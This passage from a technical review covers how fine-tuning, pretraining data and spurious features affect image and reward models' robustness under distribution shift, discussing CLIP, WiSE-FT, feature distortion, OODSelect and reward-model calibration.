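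| Accuracy (%) | ImageNet | V2 | R | Sketch | ObjectNet | A | Average of the five shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6 | 70.5 | 89.0 | 60.9 | 69.1 | 77.7 | 73.4 |
| Final layer fine-tuned | 85.2 | 75.8 | 85.3 | 58.7 | 67.2 | 76.1 | 72.6 |
| All layers fine-tuned | 86.2 | 76.8 | 79.8 | 57.9 | 63.3 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| WiSE-FT | 86.8 | 79.5 | 89.4 | 64.7 | 71.1 | 79.9 | 76.9 |

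Fine-tuning all layers added almost 10 points on ImageNet and took away 3 to 12 points on four of the five shifted sets. ImageNet-V2 is the odd one out, since accuracy there rose by 6.3 points. Even so, the model lost its effective robustness on that set. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, give this trend for ordinary ImageNet models:

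$$\mathrm{logit}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{V2}}) = 0.9225\,\mathrm{logit}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}}) - 0.4896$$

For CLIP's zero-shot accuracy of 76.6% on ImageNet, the formula gives 64.7% on ImageNet-V2, and the model scores 5.8 points above that. After fine-tuning, it scores 76.8% on ImageNet-V2, close to the formula's 76.9%. A model that followed the trend and improved this much on ImageNet would have gained 12 points on ImageNet-V2, about twice what CLIP gained from fine-tuning.

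Andreassen and colleagues took networks pretrained on large image collections, fine-tuned them on ImageNet or CIFAR-10, and tested them after every pass through the training data. Effective robustness rose at first, peaked in the middle of fine-tuning, and then shrank, even while ID and OOD accuracy were both still rising. By the end it had disappeared on ImageNet-V2, though some remained on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. Networks that started from random weights never showed much effective robustness. The peak was higher for larger networks and for larger, more varied pretraining data.

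CLIP's effective robustness does not depend on its use of text. A network pretrained on JFT could also classify ImageNet pictures without fine-tuning, once JFT's classes were matched to ImageNet's. It had as much effective robustness as CLIP, though its ImageNet accuracy was about 5 points lower.

Forgetting the pretraining data does not seem to explain why fine-tuning reduces effective robustness. Fine-tuning an ImageNet network on CIFAR-10 lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 69% to 39%. Mixing ImageNet pictures into the fine-tuning data kept that accuracy at 63%, but the network retained no more effective robustness than without them. Changing the order of easy and hard examples did not preserve effective robustness either.

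The experiments supported Mania and Sra's guess that CLIP makes different mistakes from earlier models. Every ordinary model in the comparison misclassified the same 4.8% of the ImageNet test images. The best JFT network, stopped at its peak, got about 10% of those images right, and zero-shot CLIP got about 8%. Both had unusually high dominance probabilities when paired with ordinary models. But unusual mistakes are not enough for effective robustness, because CLIP with a newly trained final layer still made them and had almost no effective robustness.

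Pretraining doesn't always move a model off the line. Miller and colleagues fine-tuned ImageNet networks on several tasks. On the FMoW satellite images and on CIFAR-10, these networks were more accurate than those trained from scratch but stayed on the same line. On the iWildCam camera-trap photos they followed a different trend, and the strength of weight decay, a standard form of regularisation, also affected the relation. Miller and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that ImageNet's variety of viewpoints helps with a camera trap in a new place but not with satellite images, which all look straight down.

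ImageNet networks applied to CIFAR-10 images without fine-tuning formed a separate trend on CIFAR-10.2, with a smaller drop in accuracy than usual. Two CLIP models were only slightly above the usual trend line on this test set, so the size of CLIP's advantage depends a lot on the distribution shift.

### Feature distortion

In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) propose a mechanism for the damage. They compare full fine-tuning with linear probing, which freezes the pretrained network and trains only a new final layer, the "head", on the network's features.

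An invented example with two input numbers illustrates their argument. The correct output is $y = 1.2x_1 + 1.6x_2$. The pretrained network already computes an ideal feature, $0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2$, so the head only has to multiply it by 2. In every training example, however, $x_2$ is 0.

Linear probing solves $0.6v = 1.2$ for the multiplier $v$. The solution, $v = 2$, gives the correct output for every input, including those with a nonzero $x_2$.

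Fine-tuning can also change the feature itself, $b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$. The coefficient $b_2$ stays at 0.8 because $x_2$ is always 0 in training, so $b_2$ has no effect on the training error. But $b_1$ grows together with $v$. If $v$ starts at 0 and the steps are very small, training ends with $v \approx 1.02$ and $b_1 \approx 1.18$, whose product is the required 1.2. The model then computes $1.2x_1 + 0.81x_2$. It makes no errors on data like the training data, but gives $x_2$ only half the weight it should have.

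The distortion happens because the head starts out wrong, so the feature moves to make up for it. With $v = 2$ from the beginning there would be no error and nothing would move. Kumar and colleagues therefore propose to train the head first and fine-tune everything afterwards. These are their average results, with ID accuracy over six datasets and OOD accuracy over ten shifted test sets:

| | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
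|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Linear probing beat full fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifted sets. It lost on the two rebuilt test sets, CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2, which fits the theory's requirement of a large shift. The theory also assumes good pretrained features, and with a weaker pretrained network fine-tuning could do better than linear probing. Fine-tuning still trailed linear probing, 61.3% to 67.1%, even when the team used out-of-distribution accuracy to choose when to stop training early.

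They also measured how far fine-tuning moved the features. On one set of animal pictures, the features of ID images moved by 0.0188 on average and those of OOD images by 0.0167. The difference is in the predicted direction but small. Both movements were about 20 times smaller when the head had been trained first, which is more convincing evidence.

Feature distortion can't explain all the results in the CLIP table, though. Most of the loss in average accuracy under shift does come when all layers change (from 72.6% to 68.6%). But when only the final layer is trained, which leaves the features unchanged, CLIP scores 75.8% on ImageNet-V2, close to the 75.5% expected from the trend. It has lost nearly all its effective robustness on that set. Training a final layer on ImageNet is apparently enough to bring a model most of the way back to the trend.

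A reward model with a new final layer starts training much as Kumar's networks did, so training could degrade its features in the same way.

### Averaging the weights before and after fine-tuning

The method of Wortsman and colleagues, WiSE-FT (weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning), is very simple. They fine-tune the zero-shot model in the ordinary way, which takes its weights from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_1$. Then they take a weighted average of each weight's old and new values:

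$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the zero-shot model, and $\alpha = 1$ gives the fine-tuned one. At $\alpha = 0.5$, a weight that fine-tuning moved from 0.2 to 0.6 becomes 0.4. This requires no further training, and the result is a single network that takes no more compute to run than either original.

The table above used $\alpha = 0.5$. The averaged model is more accurate than both the zero-shot and fine-tuned models on all six test sets, including ImageNet, where the fine-tuned model should have had the advantage. It scores 79.5% on ImageNet-V2, while the trend predicts 77.7%, so its effective robustness is 1.8 points. The zero-shot model's effective robustness is much higher, at 5.8 points, but few users would prefer that model because it is 9 points less accurate on ImageNet-V2.

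It is surprising that averaging the zero-shot and fine-tuned weights works, because averaging the weights of two networks trained from different random starting points typically gives a network no better than guessing. Here fine-tuning started from the zero-shot weights, and accuracy stays high all along the straight line between the two sets of weights. Why this happens when the whole network is fine-tuned is an open question. The result is easier to explain when only the final layer changes. Averaging the weights is then the same as averaging the two models' outputs, so when the models disagree, the average tends to follow the more confident one. The zero-shot model was more confident on most of the shifted test sets, and the fine-tuned model was more confident on ImageNet.

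WiSE-FT also helped on shifts where zero-shot CLIP performed poorly. On FMoW and iWildCam, the zero-shot model scored below 30%, but averaging it with the fine-tuned model improved OOD accuracy by 3.5 and 6.2 points over fine-tuning alone. Across six such additional shifts, averaging never lowered ID accuracy by more than 0.3 points.

In a side experiment, Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller CLIP model for ten passes over the training data at two learning rates, one ten times the other. The two versions differed in accuracy by 0.3 points on ImageNet and by as much as 8 points under distribution shift. A developer choosing between them by ImageNet accuracy would have had almost no information about which was more robust.

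Later work has kept the basic finding. *Improving Robustness of Foundation Models in Domain Adaptation with Soup-Adapters* (2025) still addresses the loss of robustness in fine-tuning and describes weight interpolation as a favourable trade-off. These papers contain less evidence about language. Wortsman and colleagues expected their results to carry over to language but tested only image classifiers. They cite Hewitt and colleagues, who eased a similar trade-off in text generation by combining the outputs of two models instead of their weights. Researchers have since tried weight averaging on reward models.

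### Why CLIP was robust

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways. Fang and colleagues separated five possible causes of its departure from the trend: the number of training images, their distribution, the use of language in training, the use of written prompts at test time, and the contrastive loss, a training objective that pulls matching pairs together. Earlier subsampling experiments had made the number of images an unlikely cause.

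To test the effect of language, the team recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet pictures. They trained one model on the pictures with this text, as CLIP was trained, and another on the same pictures with class labels. Both models followed the same trend, far below CLIP. The model trained with text reached only about 32% on ImageNet, so the comparison involves rather weak models.

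The reverse experiment partly makes up for that weakness. The team pretrained a network on only the images from YFCC-15M, a collection of 15 million captioned Flickr images on which CLIP training does give effective robustness. They then fine-tuned it on the roughly 1.7 million images whose captions contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. The network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and 18.8% on average under distribution shift, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP training on the full captions. Its effective robustness was about the same as CLIP's, although its training used almost no language.

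Prompt wording and the contrastive loss did not explain CLIP's robustness either. Rewording the prompts raised effective robustness only by lowering accuracy, much as mixing in random guesses would. Models trained on ImageNet with various contrastive losses stayed close to the trend line. Fang and colleagues concluded that CLIP's robustness came almost entirely from its more diverse training data.

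Diverse training data might help a model recognize sketches because varied photographs teach it features that also work for sketches, or simply because the data contains sketches. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) checked for the second possibility in LAION, a public web collection often used to train CLIP models. They trained a classifier to tell natural images from renditions such as sketches, and set it so that about 98% of the images it labeled as renditions were labeled correctly. They found that at least 7.9% of the images in a 200-million-image version of LAION were renditions, or about 16 million images, compared with at least 0.4% in ImageNet's training set.

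An earlier study by some of the same researchers had removed near-duplicates of the test images from the training data, and CLIP still did well. But at least 6.4% of the remaining images were renditions, such as sketches and paintings. The newer study kept only natural images, 57 million of them, and CLIP models trained on these did noticeably worse on renditions. A large part of CLIP's apparent generalisation to renditions therefore came from training on them. In the terms of Miller's Gaussian model, the pretraining data contained information about the shift.

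This revises Fang's account, but the data are still the cause. It also leaves some results unexplained, because ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet consist of photographs, and training on sketches is not an obvious reason for doing well on those.

### Which test set is in-distribution?

All the effective robustness figures for CLIP so far use ImageNet as the in-distribution test, though zero-shot CLIP was not trained on it. Shi, Carlini and colleagues showed in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) that the choice of in-distribution test can determine the result.

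Which of two models looks more robust can depend on the test set used to measure in-distribution (ID) accuracy. Suppose two models both score 50% on ImageNet-V2. The one trained on ImageNet scores 62% on ImageNet and 40% on a YFCC test set, and the one trained on YFCC scores 55% and 50%. If ImageNet is the ID test, the YFCC model looks more robust, because it has the same ImageNet-V2 score with a lower ID score. If YFCC is the ID test, the ImageNet model looks more robust for the same reason. Shi and colleagues compared 36 ImageNet models with 13 YFCC models and found that each group appeared more robust when the ID test came from the other group's training data.

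Their remedy is to predict OOD accuracy from both ID accuracies, $x$ and $y$, so that the baseline becomes a plane instead of a line:

$$\mathrm{logit}\big(\beta(x,y)\big) = w_x\,\mathrm{logit}(x) + w_y\,\mathrm{logit}(y) + b$$

They fitted it to 107 models trained on ImageNet, 15 million LAION images, or mixtures of the two. The last two columns give the average effective robustness of the 14 models trained only on LAION.

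| Shifted test set | $R^2$, ImageNet only | $R^2$, both ID tests | Robustness, ImageNet only | Robustness, both ID tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.992 | 0.999 | +1.4 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.216 | 0.982 | +9.5 | −0.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.281 | 0.937 | +8.7 | −1.1 |
| ObjectNet | 0.849 | 0.906 | +4.2 | +1.8 |

The average over the four sets fell from 5.96 points to zero. Adding a second predictor always improves the fit to the data used for fitting, so models left out of the fit are a better test. For downloaded CLIP models that were pretrained on LAION and left out of the fit, average effective robustness fell from 22.6 points to 1.3, although 7.5 points remained on ImageNet-R.

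Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models have no real advantage in effective robustness. That is right in their sense of the term, but it doesn't change CLIP's accuracy on sketches, which is what one would expect from a model that does well on LAION. Given Mayilvahanan's figures, the LAION test set probably contains renditions too, in which case it partly tests the supposedly new data. WiSE-FT models with LAION pretraining kept an average of 4.7 points of effective robustness under the new measure, but the team drew no conclusion from this because it is unclear what the training distribution of an averaged model is.

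The remedy requires knowing what every model was trained on, so it can't be used for models with private training data. Reward models raise this difficulty with both their preference data and their pretraining data. Their preference data may come from different sources, so a held-out split that is ID for one reward model may be OOD for another. The language models they are built on have usually been trained on text that nobody outside the developer can inspect.

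Effective robustness also stops being useful when all the ID scores are nearly equal. The appendix to *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) describes such a case, in which pretrained models for blood-cell images all had ID accuracies between 98% and 99.7%. Scores this close together barely constrain a fitted line, and a model's distance from the line mostly reflects its OOD rank. The OOD ranks themselves were more informative than effective robustness.

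## Datasets on which the trend is weak, absent or reversed

### Tumour classifiers at a new hospital

Camelyon17 is a dataset of small images of lymph-node tissue from several hospitals, and the task is to classify whether each image contains tumour. The OOD images come from a hospital that supplied no training data, where staff stain and photograph the tissue differently. Miller and colleagues trained a wide range of models on this task from scratch. Among the models with 95% ID accuracy, OOD accuracy ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%.

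Miller and colleagues tested several explanations for the spread. Random variation between training runs does not fully explain it, because the spread remained when they averaged each model over ten runs. Pretraining on ImageNet did not tighten the relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. Strong data augmentation, which trains a model on altered copies of each image, reduced the spread a lot but did not remove it.

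They also suspected that the test images were too alike. A model tends to get similar images from one slide right or wrong together, so thousands of images may carry only as much information as a few dozen independent ones. To simulate this, they built CIFAR-10 test sets from many altered copies of a few pictures, and OOD accuracy became more variable. Doing the same to the training set had a much smaller effect. But the similarity would have to be extreme to explain the full range of accuracies. With 100 independent groups of images, an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of about 4 points, while the observed range is 45 points.

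Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues later found a strong trend on the same dataset. Across the 944 models they trained, the correlation $R$ between ID and OOD accuracy was 0.99 at one held-out hospital and 0.80 at another. Both studies can be right, because a high correlation across a wide range of models can hide large differences between the good ones. Rank correlation, which gives extreme models less influence, was only 0.81 and 0.48 at the two hospitals.

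### A two-feature example

Spurious features can reverse a trend as well as weaken it. In this invented example, classifiers judge pictures by shape and colour. Shape points to the right class in 75% of pictures, in both the old data and the new. Colour points to the right class in 90% of the old pictures, independently of whether shape does. Every model follows the two cues when they agree. When they conflict, a model follows colour in a share $q$ of cases.

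In the old data, colour alone is right in 22.5% of pictures and shape alone in 7.5%, so following colour pays. If colour is right in a share $r$ of the new pictures, accuracy there is

$$\mathrm{acc}_{\text{OOD}} = 0.75 + q\,(r - 0.75).$$

| Conflicts decided by colour ($q$) | ID accuracy | OOD, $r$ = 80% | OOD, $r$ = 60% | OOD, $r$ = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Half | 82.5% | 77.5% | 67.5% | 42.5% |
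| All | 90% | 80% | 60% | 10% |

The trend slopes downwards as soon as colour becomes less reliable than shape, even if colour is still right more than half the time. When $r$ is 80%, the trend slopes upwards, and the model that relies entirely on colour looks best.

The direction of the trend also depends on how the models differ. Suppose they all follow colour in half of the conflicts, but their accuracies from shape alone are 70%, 80% and 90%. Their ID accuracies are then 80%, 85% and 90%, and their accuracies on new data with $r$ at 10% are 40%, 45% and 50%. Accuracy on the new data now rises linearly with ID accuracy, although the same data gave the steepest downward line before. For a reward model, answer length could have the same role as colour in this example.

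ColoredMNIST, a set of handwritten digits coloured to correlate with their labels, works much like this example. In *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022), standard algorithms did well on data where colour kept its usual relation to the label and poorly where the relation was reversed. Adding another training source with the usual relation left a large gap, but adding one with the reversed relation brought accuracies on the different sources much closer together.

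### Downward trends and the choice of models

Earlier large comparisons showed almost no downward trends. Teney, Lin and colleagues argued in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2023) that researchers had missed such trends because of the models they chose to test.

Their main experiment, on Camelyon17, used ten networks that the dataset's makers had pretrained with different random seeds. They retrained only the final layer of each network, using ten new seeds and between one and ten passes over the data, which gave 1,000 models in total. For nearly all of the ten networks, longer training produced a downward trend, though over a narrow range of ID accuracy.

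To widen the range, the team trained 24 final layers at a time and penalised them for relying on the same features. If $h$ stands for the frozen network's features and $g_i$ for the $i$-th final layer, the loss for an image is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{classification}} + \lambda \sum_{i<j} \nabla_h g_i(h)\cdot\nabla_h g_j(h).$$

Each gradient measures how strongly a layer's output responds to each feature. The product of two gradients is large when both layers respond to the same features in the same way, so minimising the sum of these products makes the layers respond differently. Among these more varied models, out-of-distribution accuracy rose with in-distribution accuracy up to a peak and then fell.

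The pattern disappeared when Teney and colleagues kept only the ordinary models with ten passes of training and plotted all ten pretrained networks together. The points formed a nearly vertical line, with similar in-distribution accuracies but very different out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracies. The large differences in OOD accuracy between networks hid the decline within each one.

Few developers would train models with this penalty, so the varied models mainly show what is possible. The team's experiments on other datasets used ordinary training methods and found inverse trends on four of five. One was WildTime-arXiv, where a small language model assigns abstracts of scientific papers to one of 172 categories and the OOD abstracts come from a different period. OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose, both between training methods and during training with a single method. Another was Waterbirds,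 which is weaker evidence about natural shifts because its makers deliberately reversed the link between birds and backgrounds.

Teney and colleagues also found downward trends in other researchers' published results. On three benchmarks for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, models with higher ID accuracy did worse on test sets designed to defeat shortcuts. The trend was upward in the same researchers' question-answering experiments, which had milder shifts.

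A developer who saves the version of a model with the best in-distribution accuracy can discard a version that would do better on new data. But Teney and colleagues have no reliable way to identify the better version without out-of-distribution labels. Stopping training earlier helps only if the model's accuracy on new data has already peaked.

### Curved trends

OOD accuracy can also follow ID accuracy closely along a curve. Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *On the nonlinear correlation of ML performance between data subpopulations*, studied shifts that change only the proportions of two groups. In one of their datasets, most cats are indoors and most dogs outdoors, so outdoor cats and indoor dogs form the minority. The majority makes up 90% of the ID data and half of the OOD data. If a model's accuracy is $M$ on the majority and $m$ on the minority, then

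$$\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ID}} = 0.9M + 0.1m, \qquad \mathrm{acc}_{\text{OOD}} = 0.5M + 0.5m.$$

The team trained 500 models on each of six datasets. Plotting minority accuracy against majority accuracy gave an upward-bending curve, which they called a "moon shape". These invented models have that pattern:

| | Majority | Minority | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 50% | 68% | 60% |
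| Model B | 85% | 35% | 80% | 60% |
| Model C | 95% | 75% | 93% | 85% |

From A to B, ID accuracy rises 12 points but OOD accuracy doesn't improve, because the minority loses as much as the majority gains. From B to C, ID accuracy rises another 13 points and OOD accuracy rises 25. Someone who tested only A and B would wrongly conclude that better ID accuracy doesn't help on the new data.

A system that chose at random between models A and C for each picture would land on the straight line between them, at a point that depends on how often it chose each one. The trained models were well away from such lines. The curve persisted across architectures and lengths of training, and whether or not the models were pretrained. It was more pronounced in the three datasets with a spurious feature than in the three where the minority was only rare. In controlled experiments, strengthening the spurious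 correlation in the training data made the relation more curved, which is good evidence that spurious features contribute to the curve. A reward-model developer who finds such a curve can still use it for prediction, but needs models from both parts of it.

The bend on ImageNet-A has another cause: the dataset includes only photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong. Suppose the ResNet-50 gets 76% of the original pictures right, and weaker models get only some of those same pictures right. After filtering, all these models score zero. A model that gets the same 76% right, plus another 4%, gets 4 of the remaining 24 right, or about 17%. Each extra point on the original test therefore adds about 4 points on the filtered one. The actual slope was at least 8, so filtering explains why the line bends at the ResNet-50's accuracy but, in this simplified example, not how steep it becomes.

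### Noisy labels and irrelevant features

A model that fits wrong labels perfectly must distinguish the mislabelled examples from the correctly labelled ones, and it can use features unrelated to the task to do so. These features may have little effect on in-distribution accuracy, but a shift in them can cause many errors.

Sanyal and colleagues tested this on a version of ColoredMNIST in which a network had to tell digits below five from the rest. They corrupted a share of the labels and trained each network until it made no errors on the training data. The OOD test had clean labels and a weaker link between colour and label. These are the approximate ranges:

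| Wrong labels | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94–95% | 85–88% | Upward |
| 15% | 84–87% | 53–55% | Upward |
| 20% | 82–86% | 46–49% | Downward |
| 25% | 80–83% | 40–44% | Downward |

The reversal accounts for only a few points of OOD accuracy at any one noise level, while the noise itself lowers accuracy by over 40 points between the first row and the last. A developer with such data would gain much more from cleaner labels than from choosing the right model on the downward line.

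The second experiment used more than 400 models and satellite images with a spurious link added between region and label. With 50% label noise, the trend was downward among models that had fitted every training label. On the same noisy data, it stayed upward among models that early stopping, stronger regularisation or smaller size had kept from fitting every label. Without label noise, the trend was upward despite the spurious link. Sanyal and colleagues found evidence that the reversals required both the spurious link and memorised noise. Because the noise rate was very high, the experiment is better evidence about what causes reversals than about how often they occur.

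Their theorem describes a linear classifier that gives weight to $n$ irrelevant features. Each of these weights has a size between $\tau$ and $M$. The shift changes only irrelevant features, by independent random amounts whose spread is at most about $\sigma$, and pushes against the weights by an average of at least $\gamma$. Let $C$ be the highest score that the classifier gives to any example it places in the positive class, with $C \le \tau\gamma n$. The chance that the shift flips its verdict on such an example is then at least $1-e^{-\Gamma}$, where

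$$\Gamma = \frac{n\,(\tau\gamma - C/n)^2}{2\sigma^2M^2}.$$

When $\tau = M = 0.1$, $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\sigma = C = 1$, the chance of a flip is at least 34% with 30 irrelevant features, at least 71% with 40, and more than 99.9% with 100. Many small weights can therefore do a lot of harm when the shift acts against all of them at once.

Adding training examples can raise ID accuracy while lowering OOD accuracy. This happened in a linear simulation with noisy labels, because the classifier memorised more wrong labels and gave weight to more irrelevant features. Without the noise, both accuracies rose. Reward models learn from human choices, which contain errors and disagreements, so a reward model that fits its training choices perfectly may perform poorly on new data even if its held-out accuracy is high.

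### Benchmarks that cannot expose a spurious feature

Many standard OOD benchmarks show a strong upward trend. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that these benchmarks lack the kind of shift under which relying on a spurious feature would lower accuracy. Some researchers have instead taken the trend as a sign that spurious features do little harm in practice.

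They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal this reliance, and show that the upward trend disappears when the conditions hold. An earlier workshop paper by three of the same researchers, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (2024), states that the correlation between the non-causal feature and the label must either reverse in the new data or become weak enough relative to the noise. In the shape-and-colour example, the new data meet this condition when colour is right in 60% or 10% of pictures, but not when it is right in 80%, because a model then still gains by relying on colour.

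Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that learned to recognise collapsed lungs partly from chest tubes, which doctors insert after diagnosis. X-rays taken before treatment would expose this mistake, but X-rays from another hospital would not if the patients there also had tubes.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues audited leading out-of-distribution (OOD) datasets, including ones from the widely used DomainBed and WILDS collections. Most failed the audit because OOD accuracy still rose with held-out accuracy, and only a few passed. ColoredMNIST passes by design when its test set reverses the correlation between colour and label. To find natural datasets that pass, the team recommends looking for outside events that change a correlation, such as a pandemic.

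Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues call a benchmark "misspecified" if it does not penalise use of the spurious feature. Teney and colleagues use "misspecification" in nearly the opposite sense, for cases where training for ID accuracy conflicts with OOD accuracy. A dataset on which OOD accuracy falls as ID accuracy rises is therefore misspecified by Teney's definition but may be well specified by Salaudeen and Chiou's.

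The main argument is sound, because if using a cue raises scores on the shifted data, a high score there cannot show that a model ignores the cue. But the trend is only a rough way to identify such shifts. Adding independent noise to every pixel of CIFAR-10 weakens the trend without changing any spurious correlation, so a weak trend does not prove that a benchmark tests for reliance on one. An upward trend does not prove that a shift is harmless either. In the shape-and-colour example, models that differ only in how well they recognise shapes follow an upward line even when colour almost always indicates the wrong label. Comparing models with known differences in their reliance on the cue would be a more direct test.

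If a user's new data resemble a benchmark where the cue remains useful, an upward trend on that benchmark may predict accuracy on the new data well. But it is risky to treat the same trend as evidence about data where the cue fails.

### Searching for subsets where better models do worse

A spurious feature may mislead models on some examples in a test set and help them on many more. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues developed OODSelect to find out whether an overall upward trend hides the examples on which it misleads them. They trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and recorded whether each model was right about each OOD example. OODSelect searches for $S$ examples on which accuracy has the lowest possible correlation with ID accuracy, both on the probit scale.

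Trying every subset would take far too long. Instead, each example gets a weight between 0 and 1, and gradient descent adjusts the list of weights $s$ to minimise

$$\mathrm{corr}\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ID}},\ \mathrm{acc}_{\text{OOD}}^{\,s}\big) + \lambda\,\big(S-\lVert s\rVert_1\big)^2.$$

The second term keeps the total weight close to $S$. The team ran the search for many subset sizes and counted a correlation of −0.3 or lower as a reversed trend. This table gives the largest subset with a reversed trend for each dataset.

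| OOD data | $R$, full set | Largest reversed subset | $R$, subset | Rank correlation, subset | $R$, random subset of that size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 | 0.84 |
| CivilComments, toxic or non-toxic comments | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 | 0.98 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | +0.28 | 0.80 |
| VLCS, objects | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 | 0.94 |
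| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 | 0.99 |
| Terra Incognita, wildlife | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 | 0.90 |
| PACS, sketches | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | +0.35 | 0.79 |

The chest X-rays provide the strongest case. With 45,000 images (63% of the set), $R$ was −0.91 and the rank correlation was −0.93. The effect also occurs in text, on CivilComments. The results for hospital 5 and PACS are much less convincing. Their rank correlations are positive, so a few models with extreme accuracies probably produce the negative $R$. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues report that using rank correlation does not change their conclusions, which is true for the X-rays but not for these two subsets.

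Most of the images in a reversed subset may have no influence on the direction of the trend, so a reversed subset of 77% does not mean that better models do worse on 77% of chest X-rays. Suppose that two models classify 100 pictures. They are both right or both wrong on 65, only the stronger model is right on 25, and only the weaker one is right on 10. If someone removes 16 of the 25 pictures that favour the stronger model, the weaker one is more accurate on the remaining 84. The trend has reversed on 84% of the test set, although only 10% of the pictures favour the weaker model.

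Because a search for reversed trends can find them by chance, the study used 60% of the models to choose the examples, 20% to choose the search settings, and the last 20% to compute the reported correlations. If the search had only exploited accidental mistakes by the first group, the reversal should have vanished in the last. It persisted, which means that different models make the same kinds of mistakes on these examples.

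The groups still contained closely related models, such as larger and smaller versions of one network, so the team repeated the test with whole families of architectures kept in separate groups. The correlations changed in strength, but the conclusions held. In the chest X-ray example, the reversal also appeared in architectures that had not been used to choose the images.

Difficulty alone does not seem to explain the reversal either. An example that every model gets wrong gives weaker models no advantage, and the correlation on the hardest examples was usually near zero, with exceptions such as −0.44 on the 7,500 hardest chest X-rays. Wrong labels could contribute to these cases. In a two-class task, a mislabelled example is scored as an error for exactly the models that classify it correctly, and the three largest subsets by share all come from two-class tasks.

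Results from zero-shot vision-language models make it less likely that wrong labels are the main cause of the reversal. These models were not explicitly trained on the ID data, and their correlations on the chosen image subsets were positive, between 0.62 and 1.00. Wrong labels should penalise accurate models however they were trained, so the difference suggests that the reversal is related to learning from the ID data. The evidence is modest, because the vision-language models may have seen some of these public datasets during pretraining. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues also warn against taking the result as proof that such models are robust.

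The paper describes the subsets as semantically coherent, meaning their examples have something recognisable in common. In the wildlife data, the chosen pictures included partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while the excluded ones included centred bobcats in daylight. For the X-rays, 68% of the subset had the label "Pleural Other", compared with 61% of the full set, a statistically significant but fairly small difference. Subsets of different sizes overlapped more than expected by chance. Automatic descriptions of the photographs were less reliable, and phrases such as "extreme weather conditions" did not consistently explain the errors.

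Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues wrote in their preprint that the upward trend is "often" an artifact of combining different kinds of examples, but weakened this to "can be" in the conference abstract. The weaker wording suits the results better because the datasets differ so much.

The checks use different models but the same examples, so they don't show whether the trend would also reverse on new patients' images that fit a description such as "X-rays with pleural conditions". To test that, someone would have to define the group first and then collect new images. A reward-model developer could run the same kind of test on preference data, for instance by collecting new pairs in which the longer answer is worse and checking whether the models with the best held-out accuracy still rank highest.

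## Reward models tested on preference data from another source

Two early studies, both from 2023, tested reward models on unfamiliar data. Their models are now old, and neither study fitted a trend between held-out accuracy and accuracy on new data. But they found misplaced confidence and success for the wrong reason, two problems that a good accuracy figure can hide.

### Confidence on unfamiliar answers

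LeVine and colleagues' translation experiment showed that unfamiliar answers lower accuracy more than unfamiliar prompts do. The team also measured calibration. A reward model's confidence about a pair is the Bradley–Terry probability it gives the answer it scores higher. A well-calibrated model is right on 80% of the pairs where its confidence is 80%. To measure calibration error, the team sorted the pairs into ten bins by confidence, took the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaged these differences, weighting each bin by its number of pairs.

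The calibration error was 14.5 percentage points when both prompts and answers were in English. It fell to 10.8 with translated prompts but rose to 20.0 with translated answers. Translating the answers lowered accuracy by almost 7 points, and the model's confidence did not drop enough to match.

The team then varied the size of the shift by inserting, deleting or replacing random words. When they damaged the answers lightly, accuracy fell faster than confidence. With heavy damage, confidence also fell sharply, and calibration became better than on intact English text. Calibration can improve this way without better judgments, because a model that guesses with 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated. Results on translated answers were similar to those on answers with about 15% of the words damaged. The overconfidence therefore appeared on text that was still readable, where a user would have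 little reason to suspect a problem.

LeVine and colleagues also tried to detect unfamiliar pairs from the rewards alone, using the "energy score" from research on image classifiers:

$$S = -\log\big(e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}\big)$$

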